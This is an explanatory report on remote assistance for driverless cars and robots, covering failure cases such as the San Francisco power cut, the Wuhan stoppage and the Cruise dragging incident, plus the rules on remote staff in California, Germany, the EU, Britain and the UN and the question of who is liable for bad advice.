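h × W > m.

If h is 1 in 100,000 and m is 1 in 20,000, the car should stay put for a wait of under five minutes and move for a longer one. These numbers are invented, and counting the harm the car does by blocking other people would shorten the limit. The comparison also requires an estimate of the wait, which the centre could work out from the length of its queue and send to each waiting car.

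### Four ways for help to fail

No single time limit or number of retries will suit every problem, because each problem leaves different parts of the system working.

| Problem | What the robot should do | What the centre should do |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Try another network, then reach a safe place using its own software | Treat unexpected silence as an alarm, and send someone to the last known position |
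| Overloaded centre | Continue alone if the risk is low, or wait out of the way | Deal with the most harmful blockages first, call in staff and stop starting new missions |
| Failed robot | Stay still, warn people nearby and report the fault | Send a recovery crew at once |
| Instruction that doesn't work | Stop repeating it, and report what happened | Pass the case to somebody with different evidence or tools, then send a crew |

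Retrying makes sense when the connection drops for a few seconds, but it wastes time when the robot has broken down. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. Once the batteries were dead, no advice could have moved the cars. A car in a jam should treat its remaining charge as another time limit and park before the battery runs out.

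A failure can also be as small as a door that a passenger has not quite closed, which can keep a Waymo car from leaving. Waymo pays local contractors about $22 to $24 to close a door and $60 to $80 for a tow, according to Jacobs in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20*. The owner of one Los Angeles towing firm said that her staff can spend between ten minutes and an hour looking for the car, and that some streets are too narrow for a full-size tow truck. On-site recovery can therefore take far longer than getting an answer from a remote assistant, which usually takes a few seconds.

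A plan also needs a limit on attempts, which AT&T's proposed centre lacked. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), a secondhand account in Italian, describes a Waymo car stuck in slow traffic near a fire on Interstate 280 in August 2025. Remote assistance failed to get it through, and the highway police drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call.

### When the connection drops in a construction zone

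A remote operator can drive a car through a construction zone that the car's own driving system wasn't designed to handle. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, consider what happens if the connection fails halfway. The obvious backup is the same driving system that couldn't handle the construction zone. It might stop safely, brake sharply in front of another vehicle or hit a worker.

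A better network reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the connection depends on masts and network traffic that the car's maker doesn't control. Brettin and colleagues would therefore allow remote driving and remote assistance only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without any connection. They suggest meeting this requirement with a separate on-board system whose only job is to bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

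This system would have to perceive its surroundings, because braking in a straight line is not enough. In an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers, a remotely driven car lost its connection and braked while a human driver was following it. A rear-end collision was likely even when the car braked no harder than a person would.

The rule would make the safety case simpler because a company would no longer have to prove that its connection almost never fails, which is probably impossible. But remote help could no longer take a car where its own software can't, and that ability is one of the main attractions of remote help. Brettin and colleagues suggest that exceptions might be justifiable when somebody is in immediate danger, or in a natural disaster or war zone.

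Their basic argument is convincing, because a system that has already failed at the task is a poor backup. But they did not build or test the separate system, and they acknowledge that it would face the same difficult scenes where the main one failed. Its task would usually be easier, because a car can often avoid objects for a few seconds without understanding what the cones mean. The task would be much harder in a long single lane between barriers, where there is nowhere to pull over.

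The rule matters less for some kinds of remote assistance. If a remote assistant identifies an object as a plastic bag for a stationary car, and the car then drives on within its operating limits, losing the connection a minute later does no harm. The danger is greatest when the assistant's instruction takes the car beyond those limits.

### When the stopped vehicle is the danger

Stopping without help is not always enough to make a situation safe. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual approach to safety is based on the assumption that less movement means less risk. That assumption holds for the vehicle's own collisions, but only if everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

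In Austin in 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. It blocked an ambulance crew until first responders steered it out of the way. Earlier in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over in severe weather, as their makers intended, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not clear the road.

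Pavement robots, like cars, can cause harm by stopping. In September 2025 a food delivery robot hesitated while crossing a junction in Hollywood and blocked a fire engine. A pavement robot can stop without much harm for most of its journey, but not while crossing a road. It should start across only if it is likely to finish, and if it has trouble halfway, it should clear the road rather than wait there for an answer.

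Tandon and colleagues want vehicles to understand the people who direct traffic, so that an officer could move a car without waiting for its assistance centre. In one experiment, under controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures, software recognised traffic controllers' gestures nearly 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. Smoke or bad weather could make it much less reliable. They also want the vehicle to estimate separately whether it has read the gesture correctly and whether the person has the authority to give it.

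Their evidence is a table of 11 incidents, chosen as examples. It shows that stopping can be dangerous, but it can't show how often, or whether cars should stop less. In four of the 11, the car moved when it should not have. One of those cars drove away from police officers.

The two papers are compatible. Brettin and colleagues require the vehicle to be able to reach an adequate stopping place, but leave open what counts as adequate. If an adequate place must leave room for an ambulance, a car could satisfy their rule in fewer places.

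### Moving after a collision

Pulling over is usually safer than staying stopped in a lane, but not always. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up trapped under a Cruise driverless taxi. According to Koopman, the taxi sent a crash alert to its assistance centre, but its software misdiagnosed the collision and began to pull over without waiting for a response. The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet before shutting itself down.

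Tandon and colleagues present this case as one in which a sudden stop caused more harm. In Koopman's account, the car dragged the person when it moved again, which supports almost the opposite lesson. After a collision, a car should stay where it is, even if nobody at the centre answers, unless it has good evidence that nobody is underneath it or in its path.

Waiting for an assistant would not have guaranteed a better outcome. Koopman imagines an assistant who tells the taxi to pull over and then misses the signs that it is dragging somebody. The assistant would need evidence the taxi's software did not have, perhaps from a bystander or a passenger.

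A Waymo car behaved differently after a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road between two stationary vehicles near her school. The car, which was empty and travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked, hit her and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

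An assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police arrived. This order was sensible because someone had considered the scene before the car moved. The case was also easier than Cruise's because the girl was no longer near the wheels. The NTSB has not said how long the car stood in the lane or what the assistant checked before moving it.

### The power cut in San Francisco

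On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars and the connection to them still worked, but the assistance centre couldn't keep up.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission that the cars' requests for confirmation at dead traffic lights caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

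Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or nearly two for each of its cars in the area. Some were ordinary waits in traffic. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the vehicle in at least 63 cases. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with cars.

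That success rate is high, but a few stops did most of the known harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The rate counts each of these stops the same as a two-minute wait behind a bus.

The surge in requests also delayed answers at the next step in the fallback plan, Waymo's telephone line for police, firefighters and other emergency staff. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a public hearing in March that the city's emergency department called the line 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor got through only by contacting Waymo's executives. An escalation line needs its own staff, because people are most likely to call it when the company's other staff are busy.

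Waymo could have paused the service sooner. Its incident response manager told the hearing that the company had not cancelled trips at once because its policy was to get passengers to their destinations. Waymo had also relied on the electricity supplier's overly optimistic estimates of when the power would return. Both reasons are understandable, but a remote assistance centre can't safely base its staffing on another company's optimistic forecasts.

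The cars' caution also caused more disruption than Waymo had planned for. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. A car waiting for confirmation is delayed by only a few seconds when the queue of requests is short, but a long queue can leave it stopped long enough to block an ambulance.

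Some robotaxis were blocking others, which made the streets harder to clear. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some cars may have to move before others can, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. An assistant who sees only one car's cameras might send it into the next blockage. A fleet manager with a map could choose the order in which the cars move.

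Waymo has since added the setting that marks a whole area as blacked out and an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. The alert might have shortened the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. At the hearing, Waymo described more training for the staff who answer the emergency line and a system for ranking urgent problems. It declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more staff for emergencies.

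These changes should help in another power cut but may be much less useful in an earthquake, because a message marking a blackout area can't reach a car if the mobile network is down too. Koopman argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. A second centre would relieve an overloaded one but would not restore a lost connection.

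### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

Three months later, a fleet in China stopped, apparently for a different reason. At around 9 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that driverless taxis from the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service had stopped in the road. A traffic officer said at least 100 were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

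凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a Chinese news article, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers. The cars then followed their minimal risk strategy, which was to stop where they were. A customer service agent likewise told one passenger that there was a network fault. But the police said only that the cause was a system failure, and Baidu had not published an explanation by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

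That passenger's car had stopped after a turn. The screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger pressed the SOS button, reached the agent and got out. Other passengers' cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out, and local media reported that people waited nearly two hours for rescue.

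Police reported no injuries, although Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars. Brettin and colleagues' simulation would lead us to expect such rear-end collisions. If a lost connection caused the stops, the case also supports their rule and extends it slightly. The cars were probably on roads they could normally drive by themselves, so they might have been able to reach an exit or a shoulder, but that ability would not help if their software made them stop at once.

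The stoppage also shows why recovery crews need a plan for a whole fleet. A promise of help within five minutes may be realistic for one car, but if 100 cars stop and ten crews each need 30 minutes per car, the last passengers would wait five hours.

Baidu suspended the service across the city the next day. Cars returned to some outer districts in August, on roads with less traffic than the centre. In June, officials had completed a draft national standard that would require a driving system to cope using its on-board software when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

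### Recording failures and spreading the fix

An assistance centre can learn from these incidents only if it records the requests that got no useful answer. A log of the assistant's answers will miss a car whose message never arrived, so the car should keep its own record of when it sent the request, which networks it tried, when the time limit ran out, and where and why it stopped. The centre should add when someone opened the request and when a crew arrived, so that reviewers can tell whether a delay came from a slow network or a long queue.

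They also need to know what the vehicle blocked and for how long. Emergency crews may have the best evidence of this, since a car can't always identify an ambulance stuck three vehicles behind it. Tandon and colleagues complain that companies and public bodies use separate reporting systems, with no central record. Waymo at first treated its count of stops in San Francisco as confidential, then disclosed it voluntarily.

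Even a good log of a failure doesn't ensure that the fix will work. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and updated their software. Another Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. In November, heavy rain in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped at flooded junctions, with other drivers steering around them, and the company paused its service there. Nobody has shown that the update caused these stops. But a fix that makes cars more likely to stop for water could easily replace the danger of driving into floods with the danger of stopping in traffic, so a company should measure both.

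Waymo's trouble with construction zones also recurred. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. There were no injuries or collisions. The department banned the cars from the state's freeways until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

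Cars that run the same software can all have the same fault, and an update meant to fix one fault can quickly spread another. The change behind Waymo's school bus violations in 2025 reached more than 3,000 cars. A company can limit the damage by giving a new version to a few cars first. Suppose a faulty update causes one dangerous error every 100,000 miles, and the fleet drives four million miles a week. If every car gets the update, the company can expect 80 dangerous errors in two weeks. If 2% of the cars get it, the company can expect 1.6, with about an 80% chance of at least one before the rest of the fleet gets the update.

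A trial like this works poorly for rare events. Sixty cars could drive for months without encountering a city-wide power cut, so it would reveal little about Waymo's new blackout setting. The company could instead replay its recordings of the 7,000 junctions with unlit traffic lights that its cars crossed in December, and check whether the new software would have crossed any of them at the wrong moment. It should also test what happens if someone forgets to remove the blackout mark when the lights come back on.

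Emergency commands to a whole fleet need the same care. In San Francisco, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park. If a centre instead ordered every car to stop immediately, it could cause a stoppage like the one in Wuhan, even with a working connection.

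## What does the law require, and who answers for bad advice?

The same company often employs the remote assistant, supplies the driving software and decides how the car uses the assistant's answers. If a wrong answer leads to an injury, the law has to determine whether the company, the assistant or somebody else is responsible. That depends partly on rules the law can set in advance about who may assist, who decides what the vehicle does, whether the vehicle must refuse an unsafe instruction, and what the company must record.

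### California's rules of April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. The DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the requirements for remote staff, and its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to commercial services.

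The rules are much stricter for remote drivers than for remote assistants.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Held for at least three years | Valid now |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash causing injury, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | Certified for each driving task | Certified for each type of request |
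| Fatigue | The company must explain how it will reduce it | No requirement |

The department had considered treating the two groups more alike. A deleted clause in a January 2026 draft (California DMV, 2026) would have required companies to name each assistant to the department and obtain a permit for them. According to the committee's briefing, companies must still identify their assistants, but the adopted section on assistants does not require this. Companies only have to keep their own list of assistants, with licence numbers and the requests each person may answer.

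The department told the committee that a foreign driving licence counts as valid. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines can therefore meet the licence requirement without passing an American driving test.

California's definition of a remote assistant closely follows SAE's. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department changed the wording after companies objected that the draft did not match industry standards. An assistant may advise a vehicle, alert it that it needs to enter a minimal risk condition, or give it new goals.

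Assistants must also be able to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. During a traffic stop or inspection, they must obey police officers and may not move the vehicle unless an officer directs them to. A company must explain how it works out the number of assistants it needs, but the section sets no minimum, so a company could meet this requirement with a staffing plan that fails in a power cut.

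### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to send an order

Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to staff a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. Officials near a vehicle must be able to reach someone just as quickly through a two-way voice device. During San Francisco's power cut, by contrast, one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

The person who answers the call must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. This is demanding, because people can need 20 seconds or more just to understand a traffic scene. A company will probably need software that opens the right car's cameras as soon as the call comes in. It must also have staff who can immobilise the car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it.

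Emergency officials can also send a geofencing message, which marks an area that driverless vehicles must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to issue the order to its fleet, but the area doesn't have to be clear by then. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, so it could enter the area before the order reaches it. A car with no connection might never receive the order, even if the company met its deadline.

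### What California leaves out

California requires a company to certify that its driving system is designed to obey traffic laws, except where safety requires otherwise. The section of its rules on remote assistants does not separately require the car to refuse unsafe advice. If a car ran a red light on an assistant's instruction, it would still have broken the law, but the company could argue that it had designed the car to comply and that the assistant had misled the car.

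A company must describe its remote assistance in its safety case, the structured argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe. The description covers what triggers a request, how long answers take, what the assistant sees, the average and maximum latency, and how the company tested the system with those delays. This gives the department useful evidence before cars go into service. The list doesn't specifically include the rate of wrong answers or how often cars reject them.

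After a collision, a company must keep the sensor data from at least the preceding 30 seconds for three years. This data may show the red light that an assistant mistook for a green one, but the requirement doesn't cover the question the car sent or the answer it received. It also would not have preserved the evidence from the school bus case in Austin, because the car hit nobody.

Companies must also send monthly reports on immobilised vehicles, covering how long each car stood still, whether remote assistants tried to move it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The committee's briefing defines an immobilisation as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, either on site or remotely. Under that definition, a car that waits 20 minutes for an assistant and then drives on by itself doesn't count. Waymo might therefore have had to report only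 about 63 of its 1,593 long stops during the power cut. However, the reporting form includes an option for a car that moved on an assistant's command, so the department may intend a broader definition.

Police can now send a company a notice of noncompliance when its car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The committee points out that the notice carries no specified penalty and that officers don't have to send the department a copy, though the adopted text requires one when they issue the notice outside a traffic stop.

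Before April, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or operating area, or require a person in the car. These restrictions can address a weakness in an assistance centre without shutting down the whole service.

The Transportation Research Board found that no federal minimum standards cover remote staff, but NHTSA has ordered companies to report crashes. California separately requires the same reports, and its requirement would remain if NHTSA withdrew the order.

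### Germany requires the car to refuse

Germany's Road Traffic Act gives the remote person the legal role of technical supervisor, defined as a natural person who can deactivate a driverless vehicle and approve driving manoeuvres (Gesetze im Internet). *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, a paper on the draft law by the consulting firm Rödl, explains that the supervisor can approve or specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle plans and carries out all the steering itself.

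Section 1e of the Act, added in 2021, requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must put itself into a minimal risk condition. The supervisor must check too, and may approve an alternative manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger traffic.

This goes further than California's section on assistants, but it doesn't solve the problem of a supervisor giving the car wrong information. If the supervisor says an object is only a shadow, the car's duty to refuse helps only if the car can still detect the danger.

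German law is also better suited to investigating a wrong answer. It requires the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner or operator, to store data when the supervisor intervenes and after accidents and near misses. The data include commands sent from outside and the quality of the connection. An investigator could therefore examine a bad instruction even if nobody was hurt.

The more detailed rules are in Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance on approving and operating driverless vehicles. As issued, it required supervisors to have an engineering or technical qualification. That background might help a supervisor diagnose a faulty vehicle, but it is less obviously useful for interpreting a police officer's gesture.

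The industry association Bitkom wants the law to let a company, not only an individual, serve as technical supervisor. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) argues that an organisation with clearly assigned roles would be more practical for large fleets. This would suit a centre where people work in shifts and several may help the same car in a day. It could also protect employees from being blamed for a badly run centre. But the law would still need to require a record of who gave each answer, or the change could make mistakes harder to trace.

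Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance that took effect in December 2025. The ordinance defines remote driving as driving a motor vehicle from outside by technical means. The person at the controls is therefore legally a driver, with a driver's duties, while a technical supervisor who approves a manoeuvre is not.

### Rules in the European Union and Britain

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it allows for a "remote intervention operator", who may help the vehicle if it is safe but may not drive it. The automated driving system must keep performing the driving task. The vehicle must also record its requests to the operator and the operator's inputs, which would make it much easier to establish who gave it which inputs.

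The EU regulation covers vehicle approval. National law largely determines who may operate the vehicles on public roads and who pays after a crash, so a company with an approved vehicle could still need to meet Germany's rules for supervisors.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an organisation, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. The operator can employ remote assistants but remains responsible for having an adequate service.

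Under the Act, a vehicle does not travel autonomously if somebody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. A company therefore can't treat a car as driving itself while a remote person watches it constantly, ready to brake. An assistant who only answers occasional requests doesn't create this problem.

Much of the detail depends on later regulations and on the conditions attached to each authorisation. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

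| | Who may assist | Who decides | Unsafe instruction | Records relevant to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A licensed driver trained for that type of request | The assistant advises and the car drives | The section on assistants has no duty for the car to refuse | Sensor data before a collision, and reports of immobilised cars |
| Germany | A qualified technical supervisor | The supervisor approves or specifies a manoeuvre, and the car carries it out | The car must refuse a manoeuvre that endangers anyone | Data from the supervisor's interventions, including outside commands |
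| EU regulation of 2022 | A remote intervention operator, who may not drive | The car keeps performing the driving task | The operator may help only if it is safe | Requests to the operator and the operator's inputs |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Staff of a licensed operator | The authorised entity answers for the car's driving | Depends on detailed requirements under the Act | Depends on detailed requirements under the Act |

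### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that manufacturers will need an audited system for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life. They must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also keep monitoring it after it goes into service, and the vehicle must store safety data.

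GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) identifies the measure as UN Regulation 185. The regulation relies more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. A parallel technical regulation exists for countries that use a different approval system, including the United States.

This approach could cover remote assistance even without detailed rules for staff. A manufacturer whose cars rely on people to interpret traffic signals could hardly show the cars are safe without considering wrong answers from those people. But the result would depend on what the manufacturer and the auditor chose to examine. Two companies could test very different numbers of wrong answers and both believe they had tested enough. A common definition of remote assistance and a minimum set of tests would make their safety cases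 easier to compare.

### Robots away from the road

Robots in warehouses and homes fall mainly under laws on machinery, workplaces and products. These laws often apply to remote assistance without mentioning it. US workplace law, for example, has no specific standard for robots, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from serious recognised hazards. A company whose remote worker drove a warehouse robot into somebody could therefore have broken the law, even though no rule sets the remote worker's qualifications.

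Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must receive enough information to understand its movement and any danger. The supervisory function may only stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and state. It does not extend to solving the robot's task. A warehouse robot that a person guides along ten axes would have to meet the separate requirements for remote control.

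Some US states regulate pavement robots. Florida requires companies that operate delivery robots to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance. It treats a company or its agent as the operator if they control or monitor the robot's navigation. A customer who orders a meal doesn't become the operator by sending the robot to their home.

For home robots, product liability may matter more than rules for operators. A new EU directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even without negligence. If a home robot accepted a remote command to pour boiling water over someone's hand, the injured person could argue that the robot's lack of a safety check was a defect. It is less clear whether a single careless command to an otherwise safe robot would count as a defect.

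US rules for small commercial drones require a remote pilot in command, who has final authority over the flight and is directly responsible for it, even if software does most of the flying. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for longer flights that would move more of the responsibility from individual pilots to the companies that operate the drones. Making one person responsible works well when that person watches one aircraft, but much less well when software flies a fleet and staff deal only with exceptions.

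### Could everyone deny responsibility?

Driverless-car companies argue that the on-board system keeps control of the driving. Koopman thinks this can leave nobody accountable. A remote assistant whose answer directly causes a crash may bear no responsibility, because the computer is legally the driver. The computer can't pay damages or go to prison, and the company can blame the wrong answer that the computer reasonably relied on.

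Koopman gives the example of a remote assistant in Central America who tells a car in Oklahoma that a light is green and that a pedestrian is only a shadow. Oklahoma treats the automated driving system as responsible for obeying traffic laws. If the car kills the pedestrian, he argues, "literally nobody" would be responsible, even if a human driver who made the same decision would have been negligent.

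Koopman's argument is probably overstated as a description of civil law. The pedestrian's family could still sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product, but they might need expensive experts to examine the software and show what was wrong with it. A family suing a human driver would only have to show that the driver ran a red light and that a careful driver would have stopped. The argument is much more convincing for traffic offences and criminal law, where there may be no suitable person to charge.

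Contracts can make the problem worse when assistants work through outside companies, as Waymo's do in the Philippines. An employer is generally liable for mistakes its employees make at work, but can often avoid liability for mistakes made by an independent contractor. Waymo supervises these workers closely, so a court might still hold it responsible, but an injured person could have to argue that question in court before the court considered the crash itself.

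Koopman also worries that if assistants officially have no effect on safety, companies have less reason to pay for experienced staff or reliable equipment. He expects competition to push companies towards the cheapest arrangement the law allows, and eventually towards chatbots that answer the requests. Waymo's training and driving-record requirements are evidence against this prediction in at least one case, but they go beyond California's requirements, so a competitor could legally spend less.

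He would prefer to make the manufacturer of the driving system responsible for negligent driving whenever the system is engaged, even if the system drove negligently because it accepted bad advice. If the system can't handle a situation, it should hand full responsibility to a qualified human driver and keep the vehicle safe during the handover. If remote driving would be unsafe, the company should put a safety driver in the car.

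Besides auditable logs, Koopman recommends that states require assistants to hold a suitable driving licence and undergo regular assessments. He also thinks they should work where the courts have jurisdiction over them. California's rules require staff to have licences and training but allow them to work abroad. The state also requires companies to show that they can pay judgments for injuries their vehicles cause, but this doesn't determine who is liable.

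### The moral crumple zone

Another way to close the gap would be to hold the assistant responsible. Koopman advises against relying on this because it could turn the assistant into a "moral crumple zone". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term for a person who takes the blame when a system they only partly controlled fails. This protects the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

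In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

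The safety driver bore some responsibility, because watching the road was the job. The NTSB also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. A worker in a moral crumple zone can deserve some of the blame and still receive too much of it, especially if the company designed a job that people predictably do badly.

Remote assistants have even less control than that driver had. They don't choose the camera angle, the wording of the question or what the car does after they answer. Their employer may time them, and they may have only a few seconds to view the scene before answering. Dismissing an assistant after a crash could look like a firm response but leave other assistants to answer the same confusing question.

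Holding the company responsible also gives it a financial reason to check safety-critical answers. Suppose a fleet needs a million such answers a year, and a second opinion on each would cost 40 cents, or $400,000 in total. If this prevented one injury costing $1 million, the net saving would be $600,000. A company that has to pay for injuries would save money by adding the second check. If it can pass the cost of injuries to the assistant, it saves $400,000 by leaving the check out, and the assistant has no power to add it.

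If companies must pay large damages when their cars move at the wrong time but nothing when the cars block a road, they may make the cars wait too often. The law should therefore also hold companies liable for foreseeable harm from stopping, such as a long delay to an ambulance.

### A cyclist at a temporary traffic light

Suppose roadworks have reduced a street to one lane, with a temporary traffic light at each end. A driverless car stops at one of the lights but can't read it because of the low sun. It asks a remote assistant whether the light is green. The assistant, who works for a contractor abroad, looks at six seconds of video and answers "Yes", although the light is red.

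The car enters the lane, and a cyclist comes around a bend from the other direction. The car brakes as soon as it detects the cyclist, who swerves into a barrier and breaks a wrist.

The industry's reply is accurate but incomplete. The car controlled its own steering and brakes, and it could respond to the cyclist faster than a remote driver working from delayed video. A reader commenting on Koopman's essay argues more carefully that an assistant may let the car set aside some driving rules, but the car should keep its basic protection against collisions. That protection may well have saved the cyclist from a worse injury.

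It does not make the assistant's answer harmless, though. The car would have stayed where it was if the assistant had said "No", and the car couldn't check the answer because it couldn't read the light.

If the law blamed only the assistant, the cyclist would have to find a worker in another country, establish which court could hear the case, and hope that the worker could pay. Even if the cyclist won, assistants would still have to answer the same question in the same glare the next day.

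Koopman's approach would give the cyclist a simpler claim: the manufacturer is responsible because the car ran a red light and a careful driver would not have. The cyclist would not have to prove whether the main fault was the camera, the software or the assistant. The manufacturer could then try to recover some of the money from the contractor.

The cyclist might also have a relatively simple claim in Germany, where the vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries it causes in operation, even without fault. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. In Britain, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the injured person and can then claim against whoever was at fault. Under both systems, the cyclist can be compensated before anyone has worked out why the crash happened.

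Koopman's approach needs a clear definition of the manufacturer. One company may build the car, another may write the driving software, and a third may run the fleet and hire the assistants. The law could make the company behind the driving system pay first and leave the others to divide the cost by contract. That company would then have a strong reason to inspect the assistance centre before connecting its cars to it.

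Whether the assistant is penalized should still depend on their conduct. If the assistant looked carefully and misread a bad image, the company should investigate the image, the question they were asked and their training. If the assistant was drunk, or clicked "Yes" without looking, a personal penalty would be fair. The company should pay the cyclist in both cases, because it chose to let one person's answer send the car through the light.
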